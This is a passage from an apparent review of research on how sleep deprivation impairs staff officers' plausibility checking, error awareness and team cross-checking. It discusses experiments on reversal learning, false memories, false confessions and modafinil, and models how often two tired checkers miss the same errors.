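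Three experts, who did not know which cadets were tired, discarded irrelevant answers. They rated how likely each remaining problem was and how serious it would be, both on a scale from one to three.

| Average per cadet | Rested | Short of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical problems listed | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Moral problems listed | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Rating of each tactical problem (2 to 6) | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Rating of each moral problem (2 to 6) | 5.2 | 4.5 |

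Tired cadets foresaw about a quarter fewer tactical problems and a third fewer moral ones. The average rating of the problems they listed fell slightly, though not by enough to pass the researchers' strict test of significance. It would have risen if they had left out only trivial problems. Olsen and colleagues suggest that training had made the most obvious problems almost automatic, so the cadets still listed those when tired.

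The cadets took the test between 1300 and 1400, well away from the circadian low, so the same people might have done worse at 0400. Some of the decline could come from slower thinking or from lower effort, since a tired person may stop writing sooner. Slow handwriting probably does not explain it, because even the rested cadets averaged fewer than eight problems in ten minutes. Olsen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kobbeltvedt and colleagues in which outside raters gave officers' plans for a rescue operation lower ratings when the officers were short of sleep, so sleep loss may impair the plans themselves as well as the lists of problems.

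An earlier study by Olsen and colleagues found that cadets on the same amount of sleep gave more self-serving reasons when judging moral dilemmas. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* reports that the cadets who reasoned best when rested declined the most, and it found a similar but much smaller change among people working nights. The best reasoners' larger drop may be partly a statistical effect, since people selected for an unusually high score on one occasion tend to score lower on the next. The finding is not enough to conclude that a headquarters should worry most about its most careful thinkers.

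The simulator result is more useful to a headquarters. An officer who has already asked whether the tankers can cross the river is more likely to check the bridge in the fuel estimate. A tired officer may never have asked, and a commander reading that officer's list of risks would have trouble noticing what a rested officer would have added, because the risks on the list would be sensible.

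## Experiments on noticing that a claim does not fit

The naval cadets listed fewer problems when short of sleep, but researchers did not test whether they would object to a plan containing an impossible claim. No standard test of that ability exists, so the evidence comes from experiments on related tasks, such as noticing that a rule has stopped working or refusing to confirm a false account. Some of these tasks are much closer to a staff officer's work than others.

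The best candidate for a standard test comes from research on false news. Participants rate the accuracy of true and false headlines. Researchers then measure how well participants tell the two apart, which corresponds to d′, and whether they lean towards doubt, which corresponds to a checker's readiness to object. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis of such experiments, reports more than 4,000 scientific articles on false news since the 2016 U.S. presidential election. But experiments that give the headline test to people after a night without sleep are hard to find.

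### A rule that changes without warning

*Feedback Blunting* (2015), by Paul Whitney, John Hinson and colleagues at Washington State University, describes an experiment on 26 adults who lived in a laboratory for six days. The researchers picked 13 at random to stay awake for 62 hours and let the other 13 sleep. Everyone took a decision test at the start, after the two nights with or without sleep, and after two nights of recovery.

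*Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, by the university's science writer, Ferguson, describes the test. Numbers appeared one at a time, and people had less than a second to decide whether to respond. Some were "go" numbers and others "no go" numbers. People had to learn which were which from the results, earning pretend money for responding to a go number and losing it for errors. Once both groups had begun to learn, the experimenters swapped the two sets without telling them.

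After the rule changed, rested people adapted within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived group still had almost no success after 40. The sleep-deprived group had found the original sets harder to learn, so the groups were already unequal when the rule changed. "Almost no success" is also ambiguous, because someone who keeps following the old rule gets nearly everything wrong, while someone who guesses gets about half right. In a later paper, the researchers describe the behaviour as perseverative, meaning that people carried on with the old responses.

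This differs from being slow. Suppose a movement officer has learned during the evening that the northern road is clear and the southern road is jammed. At 0200 the northern road jams and the southern road clears, with twelve convoys still to send. A slow officer who uses the arrival reports might lose two convoys in the jam and send the other ten by the right road, half an hour late. An officer who doesn't use the reports sends all twelve into the jam on time. More time would help the slow officer, but the other would still make the same mistake. A supervisor who judged them by speed would mistake the second officer for the better one.

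Slowness could still have lowered the volunteers' scores somewhat, because the deadline was short. But a slow person mostly fails to respond in time, and not responding is correct for a no-go number. Slowness would not make anyone keep responding to numbers that were no longer rewarded.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly in reaction to something. The sleep-deprived group reacted less to the results of their choices. The researchers suggest that a tired person may register an error but give it less weight, or may fail to connect it with the choice that caused it. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* develops the second idea and compares tired people with amnesia patients, who also have trouble using the outcome of one choice to guide the next. Hans Van Dongen, one of the researchers, told Ferguson that a sleep-deprived brain "simply can't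 process feedback", but results from 13 people who had missed two nights of sleep can't establish that.

Milder sleep loss may have a related effect. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people made poorer use of bad results after as little as eight hours of deprivation. In *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, people whose sleep had been cut short chased immediate rewards. The researchers think these people put less effort into combining results over time but still responded to good ones. A staff officer with the same tendency might give one convoy's safe arrival more weight than several earlier delays.

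The reversal experiment is only moderately similar to a plausibility check. Nobody made a claim, and the numbers had no meaning, so the volunteers could not use their knowledge of the world. They also saw a result after every choice, which is far more feedback than an officer gets after approving an estimate. The experiment is most relevant to an officer who has worked all night on an assumption that has since become false.

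### A change that people know about

Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*, tested whether tired people can act on a change that someone tells them about, rather than one they have to discover. They compared 34 people who had been awake for 31.5 hours with 15 who had slept. Participants saw pairs of letters, one letter at a time. At first, they clicked the left mouse button when X followed A and the right button for any other pair. After 160 pairs, the researchers told them that the left button was now for Y following B, and showed them 96 more pairs.

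| After the announced change | Awake 31.5 hours | Rested |
|---|---|---|
| Left click for the new pair, B then Y (correct) | 85% | 95% |
| Left click for the old pair, A then X (wrong) | 11% | 1% |
| Left click for A then Y (wrong) | 16% | 4% |
| Left click for B then X (wrong) | 23% | 20% |

The tired group mostly followed the new rule but kept reverting to the old one. They had fewer hits and more false alarms than the rested group. Calculated from these averages, d′ for telling the new pair from the old is about 2.3 for the tired group and 3.9 for the rested group.

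This is far better than the performance in the reversal experiment, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differed and these people had missed one night of sleep instead of two. Still, the difference suggests that a tired night shift will do better if the previous shift tells them which assumptions have changed than if they have to infer the changes from the message traffic.

In the first half of the test, X usually followed A, so people came to expect it. When Y appeared instead, both groups, including the rested one, wrongly clicked left about 40% of the time. If estimates are nearly always right, a well-rested officer may also approve one before reading to the end.

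Two other experiments support the finding that sleep loss makes switching harder. In *Sleep Deprivation Triggers Cognitive Control Impairments in Task-Goal Switching* (Slama, Chylinski and colleagues, 2017), 18 people who had stayed up all night were worse at moving between task goals than 17 who had slept. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task* (Honn, Morris and colleagues, 2023) asked people to press a key matching an arrow, unless a second arrow then pointed the other way. After each error, the computer made the task easier by showing the second arrow sooner the next time. Sleep-deprived people still made more errors on the trials designed to produce few. The 2023 experiment had the same group sizes and 62 hours awake as the 2015 reversal experiment, so the volunteers may have been the same people.

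### The business game

Yvonne Harrison and James Horne studied a task closer to real staff work in *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (1999). Ten trained, highly motivated people played a realistic marketing game during two 36-hour sessions, one with sleep and one without, in balanced order. They had to absorb a lot of written information and revise their plans as the situation changed. Harrison and Horne also gave them a critical reasoning test to distinguish a failure to understand the material from a failure to act on it.

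The reasoning scores did not change, but the play deteriorated significantly after 32 to 36 hours awake. The players became more rigid, repeated their errors and had marked difficulty understanding an updated situation. Their play eventually collapsed even though they were trying hard.

This combination is disturbing for a headquarters because a commander who got a sound explanation of a document's logic from one of these players might then have trusted the same person to notice that the document was out of date. But there were only ten players, and the experimenters scored how well they played, not whether they spotted false statements. Someone can recognise that a report contradicts the plan and still fail to think of a better plan.

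Harrison and Horne (2000), in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, made a general argument from this result. They criticised researchers for favouring simple tests that show an effect of sleep loss mainly because the tests are monotonous. They argued that a short period without sleep leaves rule-based reasoning intact but makes people worse at updating a plan, having new ideas and ignoring distractions. If so, a tired officer could add up the fuel estimate correctly but fail to notice the problem with the bridge.

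Horne (1988) had found a similar contrast earlier, in *Sleep Loss and "Divergent" Thinking Ability*. Twelve students went 32 hours without sleep, and 12 others slept normally. Both groups solved anagrams, which have one right answer, and took tests of creative thinking, which have many.

| Average score, first day to second | Awake 32 hours | Slept |
|---|---|---|
| Anagrams solved, out of 10 | 6.8 to 7.1 | 7.6 to 8.3 |
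| Flexibility (verbal test) | 40 to 27 | 37 to 46 |
| Originality (verbal test) | 72 to 39 | 66 to 85 |

One five-minute exercise in the verbal test resembles the first step of a plausibility check. People looked at a picture of someone doing something that seemed pointless, then wrote down questions that might explain it, along with possible causes and consequences. With practice, both groups produced more ideas on the second day, but the increase was 47% among those who had slept and 21% among those who had not. The exercise was probably too short for boredom to explain the difference. In another test, Horne paid people two pence for every word they produced beginning with a given letter, and the tired group still improved less.

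The claim that rule-based reasoning holds up under sleep loss needs qualifying. After one night of sleep loss, the Canadian students gave far fewer correct answers per minute on a logical reasoning test. A tired officer may still reason correctly, but much more slowly. The business-game study also had only ten players, which is too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

### Whether attention explains it

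Many sleep researchers prefer the simpler explanation that sleep loss impairs judgment mainly by impairing attention. Someone who misses information during a lapse in attention cannot use it to update a plan.

The size of the effects favours this explanation. Whitney and colleagues, who argue against it, acknowledge that sleep loss strongly affects vigilance tests but has smaller and less consistent effects on tests of memory and decision-making. In *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2025) found similarly mixed results in 25 studies published since 2014, of which 16 linked sleep loss to worse decisions and six found no significant effect. But most of the studies used gambling or other reward tasks, and only two used complex, realistic ones, so we can infer little from the count about the ability that failed in the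 business game.

The case against the attention view rests on separating the two kinds of failure. In the reversal experiment, the sleep-deprived people had more lapses, but the lapses could not explain their trouble with the new rule. Researchers have since hidden some of the numbers or some of the results from rested people to imitate lapses, but no version reproduced the pattern that sleep loss causes.

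Whitney and colleagues add genetic evidence from the letter-pair experiment. People with one version of a gene for a dopamine receptor coped well with the changed rule after a night awake, but their vigilance suffered like everyone else's. If trouble with the rule came only from poor vigilance, the people who coped well with it should also have stayed vigilant. But the researchers divided 34 people among three genotypes, and findings from such small genetic groups often fail to hold up.

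Lost attention probably explains part of the harm to judgment, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Reading the estimate a second time should catch the line about the bridge if the officer missed it during a lapse, but may well not help if the officer read the line and failed to connect it with what they knew.

### Misleading accounts of an event

Another group of experiments tests whether tired people accept false details about something they have seen. In *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories of Event Details*, Frenda, Patihis and colleagues showed students photographs of two crimes. After about 40 minutes or more, the students read accounts that were mostly accurate but contained six false details, then answered questions about the photographs. The researchers counted an answer as a false memory when the student chose the false detail and also claimed to remember it from the photographs.

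This is similar to reading a situation report and later receiving a faulty summary of it. Among students who did everything in the morning, those who had been up all night had more false memories than those who had slept. The difference was 0.56 standard deviations (Cohen's d, which is not the same as d′), a medium effect. Among students who saw the photographs the evening before, while still rested, losing the night's sleep made no significant difference.

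An officer may therefore be fairly well protected against a bad summary at 0400 if they read the original report while alert, but not if they first read it at 0300. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the second comparison could have missed a modest effect.

*Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in Singapore that used the same kind of photographs and 24 false details. Young adults who had been awake all night chose the false details more often than rested ones, by 0.99 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the typical tired person accepted more misinformation than about 84% of rested people. The effect of a week with five hours in bed a night was 0.53 standard deviations in young adults, which was not statistically significant, and 0.58 in adolescents, which was barely significant.

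Both experiments found an effect of sleep loss, but on different measures, so the second did not fully replicate the first. Lo and colleagues found that sleep-deprived people chose the false detail more often, but the difference was not significant when they counted only cases in which people also claimed to have seen it in the photographs. Frenda and colleagues found a significant difference only on that stricter measure. Together, the experiments make it likely that sleep loss increases acceptance of misleading details, but it remains unclear whether it changes what people remember or only which answer they give.

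The Singapore results also do little to settle the dispute about attention. After the researchers allowed for lapses, the effect remained among young adults who had missed a night's sleep but disappeared among adolescents on short sleep.

Other memory tests have given mixed results. In one common test, people study a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired" and later wrongly remember the related word "sleep". Frenda and colleagues describe three experiments with such lists. The first, *Sleep Loss Produces False Memories*, found that people who missed a night's sleep after studying falsely recognised more words. It also found that caffeine reduced these errors, which could mean that lost alertness caused some of them. The two later experiments found no difference in what people falsely recalled. Word lists are also very different from staff work, because the false word fits the list and so nothing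 about it should make anyone suspicious.

Experiments with leading questions come closer to testing whether people notice that a claim does not fit. On the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, a person hears a story and then answers questions, some of which assume things that were not in it. In *Effects of sleep loss on confidence-accuracy relationships for reasoning and eyewitness memory*, Blagrove and Akehurst (2000) found that 48 people who had been awake for 29 to 50 hours were more suggestible than 45 controls. An earlier experiment by Blagrove had a similar result, but Frenda and colleagues note that he tested the tired and rested groups at different times of day. They add that people may have gone along with the questions without their memories changing.

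### Signing a false statement

The experiment most like approving a document is about false confessions. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues repeatedly warned 88 students never to press the Escape key on a laboratory computer, because it could destroy data. About a week after this first session, half the students slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, each received a written summary of their time in the study, supposedly by a member of staff. It included a false statement that they had pressed the key during the first session. The researchers asked them to read it and type their name to confirm that it was accurate.

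| Signed the false statement | Awake all night | Slept |
|---|---|---|
| After one request | 22 of 44 (50%) | 8 of 44 (18%) |
| After a second request | 30 of 44 (68%) | 17 of 44 (39%) |

After one request, the odds of signing were 4.5 times as high in the sleepless group, although the share who signed was a little under three times as high. Failure to read the statement doesn't seem to explain the difference, because only two students failed a check of whether they were reading and understanding the material, and leaving them out did not change the results. The effect was largest among students who had earlier given quick, intuitive and wrong answers to logic puzzles.

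An officer asked to sign a colleague's or an AI agent's summary of the night's events faces a similar task when one claim in it is false and the rest are true. But the students had no true statement to sign, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. The tired students may have become worse at telling a true account from a false one, or less willing to object to anything. Asking a second time also roughly doubled the number of rested people who signed, so pressure can produce bad approvals even without sleep loss.

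In *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, Krizan and Curran (2024) describe two ways fatigue could lead to a false confession. A tired person may sign a confession to end an unpleasant situation, or may come to believe the claim. Krizan and Curran call the experimental evidence preliminary and note that nobody knows how tired a person has to be. An officer who signed for the first reason could still admit to doubts if the commander asked, but one who believed the claim would have none to report.

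### Claims that contradict a rule, a report or general knowledge

These experiments cover some kinds of implausible claim much better than others. Suppose the fuel estimate contains three more mistakes. It sends 40-tonne tankers over a bridge with a 30-tonne limit, uses a crossing that a 0200 report described as destroyed, and allows the column one hour to cover 90 kilometres of mountain track.

The weight limit is a rule. Once an officer thinks to apply it, the task is like the critical reasoning test, on which the business-game players still performed well after a night awake. The letter-pair experiment suggests that the danger is greater if the limit has just changed, because tired people tend to slip back to the old rule. The disputed account of tired artillerymen firing on a hospital would also involve a rule, in that case a standing restriction on targets.

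The evidence is strongest for claims that contradict a recent report, such as the one about the destroyed crossing. In the reversal experiment, the business game and the misleading accounts of crimes, newer information conflicted with older information, and tired people did worse in all three. In the first two they clung to what they had learned earlier, but in the third they accepted a later falsehood. A tired officer might therefore make both mistakes, first ignoring a true report that the crossing is gone and later believing a false claim in a summary that it has reopened.

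There is almost no evidence on claims that contradict general knowledge, such as the one about the speed of the column. The closest is Frenda and colleagues' survey of 193 students who had kept sleep diaries. The students read that footage of the 11 September 2001 plane crash in Pennsylvania had been widely shown, although no such footage exists. Of the 28 who had slept five hours or less the night before, 54% said they had seen it, compared with 33% of the others. In a later interview, 21% of the short sleepers and 20% of the others still said so. The researchers did not control how much anyone slept, so something else about the short sleepers could explain the first result.

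Recent work has not filled the gap. Jolley and Dinnick (2025), in *Sleep-deprived minds are more likely to believe in conspiracy theories*, link poor sleep with conspiracy beliefs, but holding such beliefs is very different from judging one sentence in an estimate. Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026), in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, include French military researchers, but they studied decision-making in general.

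The indirect evidence is mixed. According to Honn and colleagues, people who have lost sleep can generally still understand the meaning of words, so a tired officer should understand that the column is to cover 90 kilometres in an hour. But Horne's sleep-deprived students asked fewer questions about a puzzling picture, and an officer has to ask how fast tankers can climb to notice that the figure looks wrong.

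## Whether tired people and teams notice their own errors

A tired officer who is about to accept a false claim about a bridge can ask someone else to check it, but only if they know their judgment has become unreliable. In experiments, tired people usually realise that they are doing worse, but they have trouble saying by how much, and they may not notice a particular mistake. Popular writing on sleep often overstates this problem by denying that tired people know their judgment is unreliable. *Your brain on five hours*, in the newsletter livup, warns people who sleep five hours a night that they are badly impaired and "the last to know".

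The claim also lumps together several judgments that researchers measure separately:

| What the person judges | What an officer might say |
|---|---|
| Their own sleepiness | "I can hardly keep my eyes open" |
| Their performance on a whole task | "I'll get about nine in ten of these totals right" |
| A single answer | "I'm 70% sure of this total" |
| An error they have just made | "I meant to type 35,000" |

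In *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring*, Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues (2021) reviewed 28 studies. They excluded studies that asked only how sleepy people felt, because they regard feeling sleepy as different from judging one's own work. For example, an officer can feel very sleepy at 0400 and still get every total right.

### Confidence in single answers

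Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in their answers matches the share they get right. Suppose a rested officer adds up 100 columns of figures and is 95% sure of 60 totals and 70% sure of the other 40. If 57 of the 60 and 28 of the 40 are right, the officer is perfectly calibrated, and adding the 40 doubtful columns again should expose 12 of the 15 wrong totals. Now suppose that after a night without sleep, the officer gives the same ratings, but only 48 of the 60 and 22 of the 40 are right. The officer is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and rechecking the doubtful columns leaves 12 wrong totals instead of 3. If the officer's confidence had fallen with their accuracy, they would have known to recheck more columns.

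In 1994, Joseph Baranski, Ross Pigeau and Robert Angus, of the Canadian laboratory that simulated the brigade command post, compared sleep-deprived people's confidence in their answers with their accuracy. According to Boardman and colleagues' review, sleep loss did not change how closely confidence matched accuracy in this study or in a later one from Baranski's group. People generally judged their accuracy well on mental addition but were overconfident about general knowledge.

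A tired officer's doubts may therefore be a fair guide to which calculations to redo. They are probably a worse guide to whether a detail is plausible. Checking that a bridge crosses the right river is more like answering a general-knowledge question than doing a calculation, and even a rested officer may be too sure of the answer.

Baranski and Pigeau (1997) gave people either a placebo or a stimulant and tested them on a visual judgment task and complex mental addition during 64 hours of wakefulness and sustained mental work. In the placebo group, performance got worse with time awake and in the early morning, but people's ratings of their own performance mostly fell with it. However, according to the review by Boardman and colleagues, people overestimated how well they were doing on the visual task after 54 hours, so the result is most reassuring for the first two nights.

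Two other studies, including Blagrove and Akehurst's, found that confidence and accuracy were less closely related after sleep loss. Two more found that tired people were more often confident in wrong answers. Boardman and colleagues give these results little weight because the weaker relationships appeared only in some test sessions, and because the method cannot separate poor insight from a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. None of the studies they reviewed controlled for that tendency, so it is still unclear whether sleep loss makes people worse at judging their own accuracy.

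### Modafinil and overconfidence

The stimulants in the 1997 experiment were 20 mg of d-amphetamine and 300 mg of modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that armed forces have studied for keeping people awake. People on d-amphetamine judged their own performance as accurately as people on placebo did. People on modafinil overestimated theirs, most of all two to four hours after the dose. An officer who took that dose of modafinil at 0200 would be most overconfident between 0400 and 0600, during the circadian low and just before a morning briefing.

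Baranski and Pigeau accept that modafinil is effective against the decline in mental performance from sleep loss, so people who took it may have outperformed those on placebo despite being overconfident. Suppose an officer without the drug gets 70% of sums right and expects 70%, while an officer on modafinil gets 85% right and expects 95%. The second officer makes half as many errors but sees less reason to ask for a second opinion. That officer is the better choice if nobody else is going to check the work, but the choice is harder if colleagues rely on officers to flag their own doubtful figures.

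*Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* found a hint of the same effect. Sixteen people stayed awake overnight twice, taking 300 mg of modafinil one night and a placebo the other, and drove a simulator two hours after each dose. On modafinil they kept to their lane better, but their speed control and reactions improved less. They also rated their driving more highly, possibly too highly on short trips.

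Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004) followed up the 1997 result in *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*, testing healthy people who had not lost sleep. A similarly large dose of modafinil did not improve their addition. Because they were rested, the study cannot show how the drug affects judgment after a night or two without sleep. A smaller dose, or one taken before much sleep loss has built up, might not cause overconfidence.

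### Rating a whole task

People can also judge how they did on a task overall. Boardman, Bei and colleagues (2018), in *The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation*, tested 40 adults on the psychomotor vigilance test and on arithmetic at three levels of difficulty. They judged their vigilance accurately throughout but underestimated their performance on arithmetic, and they exaggerated the decline more as the problems got harder.

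The finding that tired people judged their own vigilance accurately may not apply to an officer watching a message queue. The test's counter shows people how slow each response was, while an officer who misses a one-line fuel correction gets no such feedback. In another Canadian study in the 2021 review, sleep loss made people overestimate their performance on a vigilance task. The difference in feedback between the two studies could explain why they disagree, although they differed in other ways too.

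Participants in a study by Boardman and colleagues overestimated how much their vigilance had improved after two nights of eight hours' recovery sleep. An officer returning from rest may therefore be too willing to take the watch alone. This is a particular concern after a week of short nights, when recovery is slow.

The 2021 review found that sleep loss did not consistently make people overestimate or underestimate their performance. It changed how accurately they judged themselves on 14 tasks. They underestimated themselves more on six, overestimated themselves more on five and became more accurate on three. But in all four studies that simply asked people to rate their performance, they correctly gave lower ratings after sleep loss.

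People may rate their own performance lower as they tire without having noticed any errors in their work. They may assume they are doing badly because they have been up all night, and they will often be right. That belief is useful if it leads an officer to ask for help, but the officer still won't know which of sixty totals to add up again.

Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements Across Five Cognitive Tests*, randomly assigned 182 people to either a night of normal sleep or a night without sleep. The next day, participants took five short smartphone tests three times and rated their performance on each from one to nine. The tests covered attention, addition, two kinds of memory and naming the colour in which a word appeared. In the afternoon, the typical sleepless person solved 8.3 additions a minute, 18% fewer than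 the typical rested person's 10.1. The sleepless group also rated themselves lower. Across all tests, 51% of their ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% of the rested group's.

Sundelin and colleagues then tested whether individuals could tell if they had performed above or below the median. People who had gone without sleep placed themselves on the correct side 55% of the time and rested people 59%, when guessing would give about 50%. The researchers estimated a probability of under 1% that sleep loss changes this accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

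This is weak evidence that people can still judge their own performance after a sleepless night, because the rested group judged theirs poorly too. The rating scale may be partly responsible. A seven could mean "I got 80% right" or "I did well for someone who hasn't slept", and the researchers could not tell which. Still, a supervisor who picks a checker at 0300 by asking who feels they are doing best will choose little better than at random. Testing the candidates, even with two minutes of addition, would probably be more informative.

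Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Too tired to know* describes the same project's plans for a second experiment with 300 people and its aim of finding out whether people compensate for their impairment. Whether they compensate matters more to a headquarters than the ratings, since an officer who knows they are impaired but carries on as before is no safer.

### Noticing an error just made

Electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative signal from the brain about a tenth of a second after a person makes a mistake, whether or not the person notices it. A positive signal follows between two and four tenths of a second after the mistake, and is larger when the person notices it.

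Both signals tend to weaken after sleep loss. The 2021 review found a weaker early signal in six of ten studies and a weaker later signal in five of nine, and both signals were weaker when the usable data were pooled. In one experiment, the early signal did not weaken in people who were paid for good performance, so some of the effect may come from lost motivation. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a more recent review, found strong evidence that the early signal weakens but more variable results for the later one.

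A person may still notice an error when the signal is weaker. None of the experiments that recorded these signals asked people to report each error as they noticed it. Two studies measured how often people corrected their mistakes. Tired people corrected fewer in both, though in one study only on the more confusing trials.

Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, combined brain recordings with a task that measured whether people noticed their own errors. After several short nights, 27 people noticed fewer of their errors and took longer to notice them. A separate group of 14 showed no such change after total sleep deprivation, but the study could easily have missed an effect in so small a group, and it would be surprising if short nights did more harm than a night with no sleep. An earlier study in the 2021 review also found that people on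 restricted sleep more often mistook their errors for correct answers, though they recognised their correct answers as well as ever.

This is worrying for staff officers, who are more likely to have had a week of short nights than a single night with no sleep. However, the errors in these experiments were mostly slips, in which people knew the correct response but pressed the wrong key. One theory is that the brain's error signals reflect a mismatch between what a person intended to do and what they did, such as typing 53,000 when they meant 35,000. An officer who approves the wrong bridge has done what they intended, so this kind of error detection would not help even if they were fully rested.

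### Air Force teams working overnight

Officers usually work with others, who may catch their errors. *Effects of Fatigue on Simulation-Based Team Decision Making Performance* (Barnes, Coovert and colleagues, 2004) studied ten three-person teams of U.S. Air Force officers awaiting training as air battle managers. After 40 hours of preparation during the week, each team worked from Friday evening to Saturday morning, fighting eight 40-minute simulated battles with individual tests in between. One officer controlled reconnaissance, another the fighters, and the third the bombers and jamming aircraft. A team's score was the value of the enemy forces it destroyed minus the value of its own losses.

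The researchers gave the battles the same underlying structure but changed the setting and the type of target, so that teams would not recognise them. Scores still fell during the night. In an earlier paper on the same study, *Team Performance Modeling in Sustained Simulated C4ISR Operations*, Barnes, Elliott and colleagues report that the first four teams averaged 787 points at 1830 and 439 in the battle that began at 0530, a drop of 44%.

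Addition was the only individual test that helped predict the team's score. This suggests working in a team did not fully make up for members' slower thinking. But the analysis was preliminary, and it appears to have counted each team's score three times, once for each member, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The study also had no rested teams for comparison.

The researchers also counted what one team said in the same two battles:

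| Remarks by one team | 1830 | 0530 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing strategy | 161 | 55 |
| Giving information about aircraft and other assets | 68 | 41 |
| Giving information about targets | 50 | 59 |
| Asking for information | 34 | 34 |
| Mentioning fatigue | 0 | 19 |

Barnes and colleagues write that the team asked for less information at 0530, but by their own counts the total number of requests did not change. The team asked more about targets and less about assets. The clearest change was a two-thirds drop in talk about strategy. If other teams do the same, a tired staff may keep sharing facts but spend less time on conversations in which someone might question the plan.

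This was only one team, and after five similar battles it may have had less to discuss. But *The Behavioral Biology of Teams* reports that in the few studies of fatigue and communication, mostly with military teams, tired teams talked less or stopped talking, and their performance suffered.

### Whether teams make up for tired members

*Effects of Sleep Loss on Team Decision Making* (Pasto, Thompson and colleagues, 2007) describes a Canadian experiment in which 16 four-person teams stayed awake and worked for 30 hours. Three members of each team assessed threats on a military surveillance display and sent their judgments electronically to a leader, who decided for the team. Sleep loss made decisions slower and less accurate, but the effect was smaller than when people did the same task alone. The researchers think people worked harder because they were part of a team.

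An earlier experiment by Hoeksema-van Orden, Gaillard and Buunk (1998) found the opposite. Tired people in groups showed "social loafing", putting in less effort because others share the work. Pasto and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the tasks. The leader of a Canadian team needed every member's assessment, whereas people whose tasks are independent can more easily leave the work to others.

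If this explanation is right, asking two tired officers to read the same fuel estimate from start to finish encourages loafing, since each can assume that the other will find any mistake. Asking one to check the totals and the other to check the route gives each a job that the team cannot do without, but it leaves only one person checking each part.

The most encouraging result comes from a London South Bank University study of 171 army officer cadets, described in Safety+Health's *Researchers suggest working in a team when fatigued*. The cadets solved maths problems alone or in teams, some before a period of training and others after drills, night watches and lost sleep had exhausted them. Tired individuals did worse than alert ones, but tired teams did as well as alert teams. Discussing a problem together is different from checking a colleague's finished answer, though, because a team member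 can challenge a mistake during the calculation, while a second checker sees only a plausible total.

Pointing out a mistake also takes time, and tired people may be less willing to spend it on others. Lutton (2026), in *Sleep deprivation impairs teamwork, productivity*, describes an experiment by Ellyse Greer and colleagues in Australia in which 22 people, working in teams, stayed awake for 62 hours. They earned points by dragging resources across a screen and lost points when they hit invisible barriers. Each person could see some barriers that their teammates could not, and could reveal one by pausing their own work for several seconds. By 21 hours awake, people were spending noticeably less time revealing barriers. The teams also rated their teamwork higher than their scores suggested, but such a rating is hard to compare with a points total.

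The tired players could still see the barriers, but they had become less willing to stop and reveal them. An officer with a backlog might similarly be less willing to stop and tell a busy colleague that the bridge in their estimate is on the wrong river.

A colleague also has to understand the warning. In *Sleep deprivation and its effects on communication during individual and collaborative tasks*, sleep-deprived people were slower and less accurate at building an abstract model from a partner's instructions, but pairs did better when the person giving the instructions was sleep-deprived. An officer at the end of a long shift may therefore explain a problem well to a colleague who is too tired to act on the explanation correctly.

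### Two checkers who miss the same errors

None of these team studies counted how many errors a second checker caught after the first had missed them. A calculation can show what that number depends on, but all the figures that follow are assumptions.

Suppose two officers each miss 40% of the errors in a batch of estimates. If their misses are independent, 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. If they tend to miss the same errors, the share is p² + r × p(1 − p), where p is each officer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%.

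| Correlation between misses | Errors the first officer misses, of 100 | Of those, caught by the second | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In every row, the second officer would catch 60 of the 100 errors working alone. The rows differ in how many of those 60 the first officer has already caught.

One reason two officers miss the same errors is that they have been awake for the same hours and, if they work the same shift, reach the circadian low together. Suppose each misses 20% of errors in the evening and 60% at 0400, that half the errors arrive at each time, and that the officers' misses are otherwise independent. Each misses 40% overall, but 4% of the evening errors and 36% of the 0400 errors get past both, an average of 20%. The correlation between their misses is only about 0.17, even though each officer's miss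 rate triples between evening and 0400.

A shared picture of the situation can do more damage. Suppose a quarter of the errors conflict with reports that nobody has entered on the map, so neither officer can catch them by checking it. Each officer independently misses 20% of the remaining errors. Each again misses 40% overall, but 28% now get past both, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The outdated map accounts for 25 of those 28 percentage points.

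Loafing could have a similar effect. If each officer relied on the other enough to miss 53% of errors instead of 40%, about 28% of errors would get past both officers even if their misses were independent.

Nobody appears to have measured how strongly tired staff officers' misses are correlated, so a headquarters cannot tell which of these figures is closest to its own. But what would help depends on why the misses are correlated. If the officers share an outdated map, adding a third officer who also uses it reduces the errors that get through only from 28% to about 26%. If the three officers' misses were independent, about 6% would get through. Replacing the second officer with a rested one who catches every error the map can reveal would still let 25% through, but an officer who went back to the original reports could catch some of those as well.

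## The Berlin experiment on checking an automated diagnosis at night

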